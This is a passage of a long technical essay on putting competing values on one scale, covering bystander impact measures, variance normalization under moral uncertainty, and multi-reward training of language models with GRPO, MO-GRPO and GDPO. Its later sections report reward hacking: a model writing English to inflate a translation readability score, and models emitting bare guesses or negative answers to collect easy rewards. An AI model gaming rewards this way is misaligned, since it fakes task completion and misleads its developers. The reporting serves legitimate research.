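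The future tasks, like Turner's auxiliary rewards, belong to the agent. A designer who wants to protect bystanders therefore has to replace them with the bystanders' own goals and decide which goals to include. Krakovna doubts that a measure of impact can be useful without human preferences, and suggests that these preferences could determine the weights on the options an agent preserves.

Those weights matter because reaching a goal is worth more to some people than to others, just as access to urgent medicine matters more than access to a catalogue. The goals may also reflect what people have learned to expect. Someone who has given up hope of leaving the house may aim only to reach the kitchen, and will score close to 1 while a more ambitious neighbour scores 0.2.

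The scale also depends on how the designer divides up a person's interests. "Sleep until six" and "sleep until seven" are two goals, and a resident with both can count twice as much as a resident with one. Dividing each person's total by their number of goals prevents this, but it gives everyone the same range again, including those with little at stake. A yes-or-no goal also ignores differences of degree. If the goal is eight hours of sleep, losing ten minutes counts the same as losing the whole night.

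A designer can reduce these differences by comparing people on goals that matter to nearly everyone, such as staying uninjured or keeping a home. The same probability of achieving one of these goals will still be worth more to some people than to others, but probably by a smaller factor than for goals they choose themselves. But these goals leave out most of the ways a delivery robot affects people on a street. A resident who loses a night's sleep is uninjured and still has a home, so the robot would pass under the window however much weight it gave the resident.

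## Giving each party's preferences the same variance

Variance normalization gives every party's values the same spread. It subtracts a party's mean value from each of its values and divides the results by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so every option affects the scale.

In the delivery example, the three task rewards have a mean of about −29.3 and a standard deviation of about 24.6. The resident's figures have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of about 10.8.

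| Option | Task score | Resident's score | Sum at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under the window | 0.787 | −1.389 | −0.602 |
| Go around the block | 0.624 | 0.463 | 1.087 |
| Go around, carry up the parcel | −1.411 | 0.926 | −0.485 |

The robot takes the detour at any weight between about 0.088 and 4.4, including 1. Multiplying the resident's figures by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the scores stay the same. The thresholds are close to those under range normalization (0.093 and 4.6) because the extremes account for most of the spread when there are only three options.

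### Equal say

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this scale in 2013, and William MacAskill applied it in 2014 to people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Such a person adds up the theories' scores, weighted by their credence in each theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defended the scale together in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), which treats the lack of a common unit between theories as formally the same problem as comparing people's utilities.

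The paper judges scales by a principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. Two earlier proposals fail this test. Andrew Sepielli mentioned equalizing the gap between the average and the best option, and Amartya Sen's suggestion amounts to equalizing the gap between the average and the worst. Suppose one party values nine options at 10 and a tenth at 0, while another values the nine at 0 and the tenth at 10. The second party's preferences are the first's turned upside down, so neither should have more influence. But the gap between average and best is 1 for the first party and 9 for the second, so equalizing it magnifies the first party's preferences nine times as much as the second's. Equalizing the gap between average and worst does the reverse. Both parties have a standard deviation of 3, so variance normalization scales them equally.

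Range normalization passes that test but favours parties who sort all options into just two classes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. If both theories are given equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the first as ten billion lives of agony are under the second, so Sophie must tell the truth.

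The same thing can happen with two residents. One cares only about sleeping through the night, and values 50 of 100 options at 1 and the other 50 at 0. The second values 49 options at 0.45, 49 at 0.55, one at 0 and one at 1. Both residents' values range from 0 to 1, but in an ordinary decision the first has 1 unit at stake and the second has 0.1. Dividing each resident's values by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first and about 0.086 for the second, changes these stakes to 2 and about 1.16. The first resident still has more influence, but less than twice as much instead of ten times as much.

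An obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If a decision matters little according to a theory, perhaps that theory should be overruled. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. But they defend it as a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare, and to stop a theory with a tiny credence from determining nearly every choice. The appeal to fairness is stronger for bystanders, because they are people, but no stronger for a delivery than for a theory.

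### Distance and voting power

The paper gives two formal arguments for equal variance. The first represents each party's values as a point with one coordinate for each option. A party that is indifferent among all the options has no influence, and its point lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. A party has more influence the further its point is from that line.

The resident's point is (−20, 0, 5). The nearest point on the line of indifference is (−5, −5, −5), at a distance of √(15² + 5² + 10²), or about 18.7. This distance is √3 times the standard deviation of the resident's three values, which is about 10.8. With n options, every party's distance is √n times its standard deviation, so parties with equal distances have equal variances.

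This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median. If we take only the largest difference, equal distance means an equal range, so range normalization also gives equal say under that definition. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues lean towards straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they don't think this is conclusive.

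The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose we give a party a tiny amount of extra weight without knowing what the others want. The chance that this changes the decision from option B to option A is proportional to how much more the party values A than B. If the decision changes, the party gains that same amount, so its expected gain is proportional to the amount squared. Averaging these squares over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Parties with equal variance therefore expect to gain equally from a little extra weight.

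If we count only the chance of tipping the decision, not the size of the gain, the argument supports equalizing the average absolute difference between options instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to count the gain too, and variance is the only measure that both of their arguments can support. Their proof assumes that all options start out equally likely to win, and that whether one option is present doesn't depend on which others are. Neither assumption holds for a delivery robot, whose task nearly always favours the shortest route.

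*Intertheoretic utility comparison* argues for equalizing the gap between a random policy and the best one, since an agent's purpose is to close that gap. But it credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists strategic lying when a party doesn't know what the others want. If the resident claims to value a quiet night at 5 instead of 0, the normalized difference between a broken night and a quiet one rises from 1.85 to 2.12, but the difference between a quiet night and the parcel falls from 0.46 to zero. The lie helps the resident only if they know that the first comparison will decide the outcome.

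### Which options count

Calculating a variance requires a list of options and a probability for each. We gave the three options equal probabilities above, but the result can be very sensitive to those probabilities. Suppose we again add the option of breaking down the resident's door, at a loss of 2,000 points.

| Probability of the door option | Weight above which the robot takes the detour |
|---|---|
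| Not on the list | 0.088 |
| One in a million | 0.089 |
| One in a thousand | 0.52 |
| One in four | 7.6 |

Range normalization puts the threshold at 7.4 once the option is on the list, however unlikely it is. Variance normalization therefore protects against far-fetched options only if the designer gives them small enough probabilities. If all the options have the same probability, it does slightly worse than range normalization in this example.

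Unlike range normalization, variance normalization also has the weakness that listing near-copies of an option can change the result. If we list ten slightly different lines along the pavement as ten versions of the direct route, and all twelve options have equal probability, the threshold rises from 0.088 to about 0.114. The ranges stay the same because the copies don't change anyone's best or worst outcome. Variance normalization violates Peitler and Schlag's axiom that adding a redundant option can't change the ranking of the others.

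Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which normalize within each decision, from broad ones, which normalize across all the decisions an agent might face. They prefer broad methods because narrow ones can't treat one decision as more important to a party than another, and can lead to cycles. Suppose one party has 40% of the weight and ranks three options C, B, A, from best to worst. Two other parties have 30% each. One ranks the options A, C, B and the other ranks them B, A, C. If the agent faces only two options at a time, every narrow method gives each party's favourite the same advantage, so the side with more weight wins. B then beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%.

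For the broad version, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the probabilities from the agent's fundamental prior, meaning its degrees of belief before any evidence about which options it will face. If they used its current beliefs, the scale would shift whenever the agent learned something, and the agent could make choices that it knew it would soon regret. They admit that hardly anyone could apply the broad version, because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving a procedure for making it, but a robot needs such a procedure.

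Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds both versions unsatisfactory. If a theory has no upper or lower limit on value, the variance may not exist unless the probabilities make extreme options rare enough. Gustafsson considers the appeal to a fundamental prior ad hoc and finds it implausible that the right choice today should depend on beliefs held long ago. The prior also doesn't solve the problem of copies, since adding a duplicate option still increases the total probability of that kind of option.

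Gustafsson objects that, with only two options, the narrow version gives the same answer as range normalization. An agent whose credences will shift can then follow a plan that has lower expected value, according to every theory it believes in, than another available plan. A robot whose caring weight is 0.9 in the morning and 1.1 in the evening could do the same. Suppose that each morning it can gain 1 point for the task by taking 3 from the resident, and each evening it can gain 1 point for the resident by taking 3 from the task. Normalization treats the two parties' stakes in each trade as equal, so the robot favors the task in the morning and the resident in the evening. It makes both trades, and each party loses 2 points a day that it would have kept if the robot had refused both.

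### Voting with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman needed a procedure that a program could follow through a long series of actions. They start from a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards. Every theory receives the same voting budget, and the same rule determines how much of the budget its votes use. The agent then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

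They multiply each theory's vote, rather than its budget, by its credence so that splitting a theory in two makes no difference. Suppose that a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and that a rule-based theory has a credence of 0.4 and a utilitarian one 0.6. If these credences were the budgets, the largest possible votes would be √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and the utilitarian theory would win. But splitting the rule-based theory into two variants, with a credence of 0.2 each, would give them a combined vote of 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89, which is enough to win, even if the variants agreed about the case at hand.

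The first algorithm, Nash voting, repeats three steps:

1. Each theory casts a positive or negative vote on every available action.
2. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
3. Each theory pays for its votes from a budget that has to last for the whole episode. A theory that tries to overspend gets only the votes it can afford, and has nothing left for later.

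Each theory has its own neural network, which votes on its behalf and learns to get the best results for it against the others. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten doesn't change which votes serve it best, so the method is invariant to rescaling. In the main experiments, the price of a vote is its absolute size, because training was less stable when the price was the square of that size.

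### Variance voting

Under Nash voting, a theory can put its whole budget behind an action that it only slightly prefers. Variance voting prevents this by requiring each theory's votes to be its own values on a new scale. Let Q_i(s, a) be theory i's Q-function under the agent's actual policy, and let μ_i(s) be the average of its values over the n actions available in state s. The theory's variance is

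σ_i² = average over visited states s of [(1/n) × Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²],

and the agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ_i C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε),

where C_i is the credence in theory i. The constant ε is one millionth, and prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent to everything.

The average over visited states follows from the voting budget. Ecoffet and Lehman return to Nash voting, but each vote now uses budget equal to its square, the series of states is fixed, and votes must equal (Q_i(s, a) − β(s))/α. Each theory can choose only the shift β(s) and the scale α. The shift changes every action's vote by the same amount, so it can't affect the outcome, and setting it to the mean μ_i(s) uses the least budget. To make its votes as large as possible, the theory then makes α as small as its budget allows. Because the budget covers the whole episode, the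 resulting α² is the average variance across the states, up to a constant that is the same for every theory.

If the agent normalized the variance in each state separately, it would treat every decision as mattering equally to every party. Suppose our robot can choose only between the direct route and the detour, and that half of its deliveries are by day, when passing under the window lowers the resident's welfare by 1 point instead of 20. The task's standard deviation is 2 at both times, while the resident's is 10 at night and 0.5 by day. Normalizing each decision separately makes the two routes tie at weight 1, both day and night. If we average the variances first, the resident's common standard deviation is √((100 + 0.25)/2), or about 7.1. The robot then takes the detour at weights above about 0.71 at night and above about 14 by day. At weight 1, it takes the detour at night, when the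 resident is asleep, and the direct route by day, which seems sensible.

This is a broad method with a definite set of probabilities. An agent can estimate how often it visits each state, so it doesn't need a fundamental prior. But these frequencies depend on the agent's own behaviour. The result also depends on how the programmer divides behaviour into actions, as with copies of a route.

### The trolley experiments

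Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grids based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In the classic version, the agent can throw a switch to divert the trolley towards one bystander. The other versions add a large man the agent can push onto the tracks to stop the trolley, or a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. The number of people on the main track, X, varied between 1 and 10 during training. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the rule-based one mainly counts harm that the agent causes.

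| Test | Options | Utilitarian scores | Rule-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch; do nothing | −1; −X | −1; 0 |
| Double | Push; switch; do nothing | −1; −2; −X | −4; −1; 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch; do nothing; doomsday | −1; −X; −300 | −1; 0; −10 |

In the double test, two people stand on the side track instead of one. The researchers trained the agents for 10 million steps, then mapped their choices for 300 levels of credence and 300 values of X. They trained each variant only once and, where training was unstable, selected a typical map by eye, so the exact boundaries are less reliable than the overall patterns.

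When the researchers multiplied the rule-based scores in the classic test by ten, a plain credence-weighted sum made different choices, confirming that it depends on units. At equal credences, the sum favours switching when X is above 2 under the original scores, but only when X is above 11 under the multiplied ones, which never happens in this test. Variance voting gave the same results with both sets of scores.

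Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won the classic test, regardless of the stakes, X. The episode contains only one decision, so saving votes has no benefit. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with a new X for the second, the utilitarian theory sometimes saved its budget if few people were in danger in the first. The first decision then depended somewhat on the stakes.

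Variance voting responded to the stakes even with only one decision, because its scale comes from many episodes with different values of X. In a simplified version with one choice per episode and X spread evenly between 1 and 10, the typical utilitarian difference is about 5.2 points and the rule-based difference is 1. With equal credence in each theory, the agent would throw the switch when X is above about 6.2. If X were 5 in every episode, the two theories would tie, just as two parties do under range normalization.

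In the double test, when X is above 2, throwing the switch is a compromise that is second best for both theories. Nash voting practically never chose it. Instead, the agent took the preferred option of whichever theory had more credence, either pushing the man or doing nothing. Part of the cause was that each network had adapted too closely to its opponent. When the researchers trained the networks against randomly chosen opponents, including a made-up theory with altered scores, the agent sometimes threw the switch. Variance voting chose the switch whenever the credences were fairly close, and over a wider range of credences as X grew.

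In a fourth test, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Lying without pushing breaks a rule and saves nobody, so it is bad for both theories. An agent that learned each theory's values by standard Q-learning often did exactly that. Q-learning assumes that the best action for a theory will follow at the next step, so the utilitarian theory voted heavily for the lie and then lost the vote on pushing. Variance voting avoids this error by learning from the action the agent actually takes next. Nash voting also avoided it, apart from small instabilities.

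Irrelevant options can change the result of variance voting. Neither theory ever favours the doomsday action, but making it available changed the result from throwing the switch to doing nothing in many cases. With X fixed at 5, adding doomsday raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2 to about 140 and the rule-based one from 0.5 to about 4.5. The utilitarian vote on the trolley therefore shrinks by a factor of 70, and the rule-based vote by a factor of nine. At equal credences, the two votes were tied before doomsday was added, and afterwards the vote for doing nothing is nearly eight times as large as the vote for throwing the switch.

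Nash voting did not have this problem. A program could also delete options that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favored doomsday would bring that option back, even if the theory had very little credence. They suspect that no complete solution exists. By Arrow's theorem, a deterministic voting method that isn't a dictatorship must sometimes either choose an option that every party considers worse than another or let irrelevant options affect the result. Variance voting never chooses an option that every party considers worse, and Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without a proof, that irrelevant options never affect the result of Nash voting.

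The theorem doesn't apply to random voting, but random voting has other dangers. If the agent picked a theory at random at every step, in proportion to credence, a theory with a credence of 0.1% that recommended permanently shutting down the internet would have about a 63% chance of being picked at least once in a thousand steps. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, also use chance, but in an imaginary parliament whose delegates represent theories in proportion to credence.

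### A policy that never settles

The variances depend on which states the agent visits, which depends on its policy, which depends on the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which the policy and variances never converge. Two theories have equal credence. At the first step, theory 1 prefers the right-hand path by 100 points and theory 2 prefers the left-hand path by 100. Each path leads to a second decision, on which the theories agree, but the theory that preferred that path has more at stake in the decision than the other theory does.

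If the agent goes left, the average variances are 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2. Theory 1's smaller variance makes its votes slightly larger, so the agent switches to the right-hand path. On that path theory 2 has the smaller variance, so the agent switches back. A policy that took each path half the time would be stable, but the algorithm always picks a single best action. The researchers outline a version that could learn to randomize and expect it to converge, but they didn't test it.

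The variances did converge in the researchers' own experiments. Variance voting was stable apart from slight oscillation in the test with the guard, but Nash voting often wasn't. With two double trolley problems in a row, Nash voting never settled, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a stable outcome existed.

### A share of influence

To apply variance voting to a task and a bystander, we replace the two theories with the delivery and the resident. The caring weight w now sets the resident's share of the total influence, w/(1 + w), instead of how many steps a broken night is worth. A weight of 1 gives the resident half the influence, and a weight of 0.25 gives a fifth.

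That exchange rate now depends on what other situations the robot encounters. In the day-and-night example, the robot took the nighttime detour at weights above 0.71. If only 1% of its deliveries were at night, that threshold would fall to about 0.11, because little of the resident's influence would go to the daytime visits. If all of its deliveries were at night, the threshold would be 1. A robot with a weight of 0.5 would therefore wake the resident if it always worked at night but not if it rarely did, even though the loss of sleep on any one night is the same.

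Equal influence also keeps the robot from responding when all of a party's gains and losses grow or shrink together. Suppose that engineers fit the robot with quiet wheels and the recipient's parcels become less interesting, so that all the resident's gains and losses shrink to a thousandth of their former size. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the rescaled preferences stay the same, and the robot still makes the detour to spare the resident a sound they can barely hear. If the wheels instead became a thousand times louder and the parcels a thousand times more valuable, the robot wouldn't take any more care than before.

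Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, argue that we can't simply normalize away large, real differences in how much importance theories attach to a decision. Their example is a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. Under a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a rule-based theory with a credence of 0.01, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory favoring that room has a credence of only 0.01. Normalizing over this one decision would make the gap between the rooms the same size under both theories, and the robot would go left.

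Szabo and colleagues also want to prevent such dominance. But they keep the original numbers, which they assume are comparable, and change how the robot combines them. One of their proposals is to choose the option with the highest weighted median score. With two parties of unequal weight, the weighted median is the score of the party with more weight, so this robot also goes left.

Ignoring the smaller party makes more sense for theories than for bystanders. A credence of 0.01 means that the rule-based theory is probably wrong, so its 10,000 points may not correspond to any real loss. But a caring weight of 0.01 doesn't make the robot any less likely to break the resident's leg. Letting the smaller party decide looks fanatical when that party is a theory, but a bystander's serious injury may deserve to outweigh the task.

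The designer also has to decide who counts as a party. Ecoffet and Lehman follow MacAskill in first adding up any theories that already share a scale and treating the result as one theory. If fifty residents' welfare figures are comparable, the robot would add them up and normalize the total. The fifty residents would then have the same influence as one, unless the designer raised their weight. If the robot instead normalized each resident separately and gave the task and each resident a weight of 1, the task would have 1/51 of the influence.

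A regulator could require robots to give bystanders half the influence, and a manufacturer couldn't evade this by dividing the residents' figures by a hundred. But the manufacturer would still control the situations over which the robot calculates its variances. If it added a few simulated disasters that were terrible for the residents and only mildly bad for the delivery, they would have the same effect as the doomsday action. Most of the residents' influence would go toward preventing disasters that the robot was never going to cause, and little would be left to keep it from waking them.

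## Normalizing several rewards when training large models

Developers who train a language model on several rewards have to put different quantities on one scale. One reward may measure how helpful a reply is to the user, and another how harmless it is to the user and to people outside the conversation, such as the target of a message the user wants written. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested variance normalization in this kind of training. Their experiments show what effect a weight has once the rewards have equal spreads, although most of them rewarded qualities such as correctness and brevity rather than anyone's welfare.

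### From scores to training signals

Many of the scores come from reward models, neural networks trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that only the ranking of replies is trustworthy, because a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference in quality for some pairs and mean nothing for others.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, turns the scores into training signals as follows:

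1. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt.
2. The algorithm multiplies each reply's scores by their weights and adds them up.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model so that replies with positive advantages become more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely.

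In the hypothetical group below, both rewards have a weight of 1. The last two columns compare GRPO with a version that normalizes each reward before adding them.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | 1.23 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 1.79 |
| C | 4 | 0.6 | −0.41 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | −1.41 | −1.79 |

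The helpfulness scores have ten times the standard deviation of the harmlessness scores. If we add the scores before normalizing, the algorithm most encourages reply A, which is the most helpful and also the most harmful. B overtakes A only when the weight on harmlessness is above 3.3. Dividing the totals by their standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales both rewards' contributions by the same factor. If we normalize each reward before adding, B has the highest advantage, and it stays ahead of A at any harmlessness weight above 0.33.

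In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, the correlations are about 0.995 and 0.1. Their method normalizes each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71. Rescaling any one reward then leaves the advantage unchanged.

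This is the variance normalization that philosophers have defended as giving each party an equal say, with the replies to one prompt as the options. Like other methods that normalize each decision separately, it produces a tie when there are only two replies, the rewards favour different ones, and the weights are equal.

### Tests of MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues first tested an agent that repeatedly chose among 50 options. Its three rewards had almost the same average for any given option, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO learned all three. The noisiest reward had the widest spread only because of its noise, so a designer would have had no reason to want it to dominate.

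The second test was translation from English into Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models with about 3 billion parameters each and used GPT-4o-mini to compare their translations with those of the untrained versions. After GRPO training, the Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini rated its translations better only 35.6% of the time. The Llama model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. With MO-GRPO, its readability rose only to 0.69, but its accuracy rose to 0.66, and its translations were rated better 68.8% of the time. For Sarashina, the rate was 66.0% with GRPO and 76.8% with MO-GRPO. For Qwen, it was 53.0% with GRPO and 88.8% with MO-GRPO.

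Much of the problem came from a readability score that a model could raise without translating anything. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for writing in a language other than Chinese removed most of the advantage of normalizing. The shares fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates were 71.5% and 74.0%.

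The third test paired a reward model that tended to score long answers higher with a conflicting reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left the scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the best outcome when two important objectives conflict. But giving the rewards equal influence can also mean that training achieves very little, which a designer who cares more about one objective may not want.

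Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance, using an older set of translations. This also avoided the one-sided training, so it seems the rewards needed a reasonable scale, but not one recalculated for every prompt. However, they warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make training with fixed values unstable.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports the same effect of spread in an experiment with synthetic speech. Without normalization, the score for sound quality, which varied more, improved faster than the score for similarity to the target speaker. Dividing each score by its standard deviation reduced this difference in speed.

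### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward before adding, but does so to make earning several rewards give a stronger signal than earning one. Suppose a model writes two replies and two rewards each give 0 or 1 point. If the first reply gets nothing, GRPO produces the same advantages, about −0.71 and 0.71, whether the second reply earns one reward or both. GDPO produces −0.71 and 0.71 if the second reply earns one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both. The algorithm then normalizes the combined advantages over the whole batch of prompts to keep their size stable as the number of rewards grows.

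Normalizing each reward separately doesn't always preserve a signal. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. GRPO gives every reply an advantage of zero because the totals are equal. GDPO's combined advantages are also zero at equal weights, because the two normalized sets of scores are exact opposites.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained language models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. On average over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. It formatted 76.3% of its outputs correctly with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never taught the model the format.

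The second experiment rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping replies to at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On the AIME, a difficult school competition, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters originally solved 29.8% of problems and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of replies. GRPO reduced overlong replies to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%, while GDPO reduced them to 6.5% and kept accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%. In larger models, GDPO did lower accuracy, but by less than GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1% under GDPO and to 50.2% under GRPO.

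Other groups' results are mixed. In a similar tool-calling test, *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) found that GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 81.0% to 97.1%, and accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4%. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, which are closer to a user's and a bystander's interests. GDPO scored only very slightly higher than GRPO on both helpfulness (5.17 against 5.11) and harmlessness (6.44 against 6.41). In mathematics, GDPO's replies were shorter, but its average accuracy was lower (59.3% against 60.7%).

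*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a simpler baseline. It attributes this to normalization across many rewards, which diluted the signal for correct answers. But some of the runs crashed or ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against GDPO.

### Changing a weight after normalization

If normalization gave weights a reliable meaning, halving a weight should noticeably reduce that reward's effect. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model by fixing the correctness weight at 1 and lowering the length weight. They also tried a conditioned length reward, which a reply earns only if it is short and correct. The table shows the results for GDPO on the AIME.

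| Length weight | Ordinary reward: replies over limit | Ordinary reward: accuracy | Conditioned reward: replies over limit | Conditioned reward: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 53.1% | 12.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.5% | 54.4% | 31.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 53.8% | 32.1% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 54.7% | 32.8% | 57.7% |

Before training, 85.6% of the model's replies exceeded the length limit. Halving the ordinary weight on the length reward hardly weakened the pressure to be brief, and even with a quarter of that weight, fewer than 4% of replies were too long. Liu and colleagues attribute this to writing less being much easier for a model to learn than solving harder problems. Early in training, the length reward quickly reached its maximum while correctness fell.

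Small group sizes may also contribute. These experiments used 16 replies per prompt. Suppose half are correct, and only one of the 16 is too long, which is also correct. That reply's normalized scores are about +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length. The length score is so low because no other reply is too long, which puts this one far from the group's mean. With a length weight of 0.5, its total is about −0.91, so training discourages a correct answer for being long. The total is positive only when the weight is below about 0.26. As a reward becomes easier to earn, normalization magnifies each remaining failure, which can offset a lower weight.

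Conditioning the length reward on correctness had a larger effect than changing the weight, and it improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effects of weights become more predictable under this rule. For GDPO on the AIME, however, nearly all the change occurred between weights of 1 and 0.75, so it was still far from proportional to the weight.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found much worse failures when an easy reward competed with a hard one. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and gave an extra reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

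| Training | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum, GRPO | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO | 21.3% | 9 |
| Equal sum, MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

The model learned to write a bare guess under every sum, even though short, correct solutions exist. Li and colleagues explain why using a simplified setting. In it, guessing always earns the reward for brevity and never the one for correctness, while working through a problem earns the correctness reward 90% of the time and never the brevity reward. The expected total is therefore 1 for guessing and 0.9 for working through the problem. They prove that training then moves towards guessing, on average, even if the model starts by working through most problems.

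Giving brevity a lower weight should reverse that comparison, but GRPO can cancel the lower weight. If none of the replies to a hard prompt is correct, their totals differ only in brevity. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0 and 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes the model to make short guesses on the hardest problems as strongly as if brevity had full weight.

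In a second test, Li and colleagues gave the extra reward for a negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on this reward. At every weight, the model eventually gave negative answers almost every time, though lower weights delayed this. The larger model, at a weight of 0.1, did not switch to negative answers and still solved 61.6% of the problems. A weight that is safe for one model can therefore fail for another, even when the rewards have the same units.

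Under the rule in the last row of the table, an answer must be correct to earn any other reward. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 1/2, and a correct short answer 1. To decide which reward should come first, Li and colleagues briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward and choose the reward that changes the model least. This test is meant to identify the reward that is hardest to exploit, which may not be the most important one.

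The same rule would be awkward to apply to a bystander's welfare. If our delivery robot got credit for sparing the resident only on trips it completed, it would have no reason to abandon a delivery to prevent an injury. If it got credit for delivering only on nights without any disturbance, the slightest noise would cancel all the credit for the delivery.

### Equal influence and equal welfare

Even during training, normalizing rewards separately equalizes their influence only on prompts where both vary. Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's influence by adding up its squared advantages over a batch. Suppose a batch contains 100 prompts with four replies each. Helpfulness varies between the replies to every prompt, but harmlessness varies for only four prompts. Under GDPO, each prompt on which a reward varies adds 3 to that reward's influence, so helpfulness totals 300 and harmlessness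 12.

Zheng and colleagues correct this by multiplying the rarer reward's advantages by the square root of the ratio, here √25 = 5, up to a fixed limit. In their tool-calling test, the median format score reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps with the correction, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. The final results differed less. The correction matters for bystanders because most requests to a language model affect nobody outside the conversation, so a reward for protecting bystanders would rarely vary and would have little total influence under GDPO.

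Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much a given improvement counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a single yes-or-no reward and large groups, GRPO weights an improvement at a success rate of p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Raising the rate from 99% therefore counts about five times as much per percentage point as raising it from 50%. If success means that a reply harms nobody, preventing one more harmful reply in a hundred counts more on a prompt where harm is rare than on one where half the replies are harmful, even though the harm prevented is the same.

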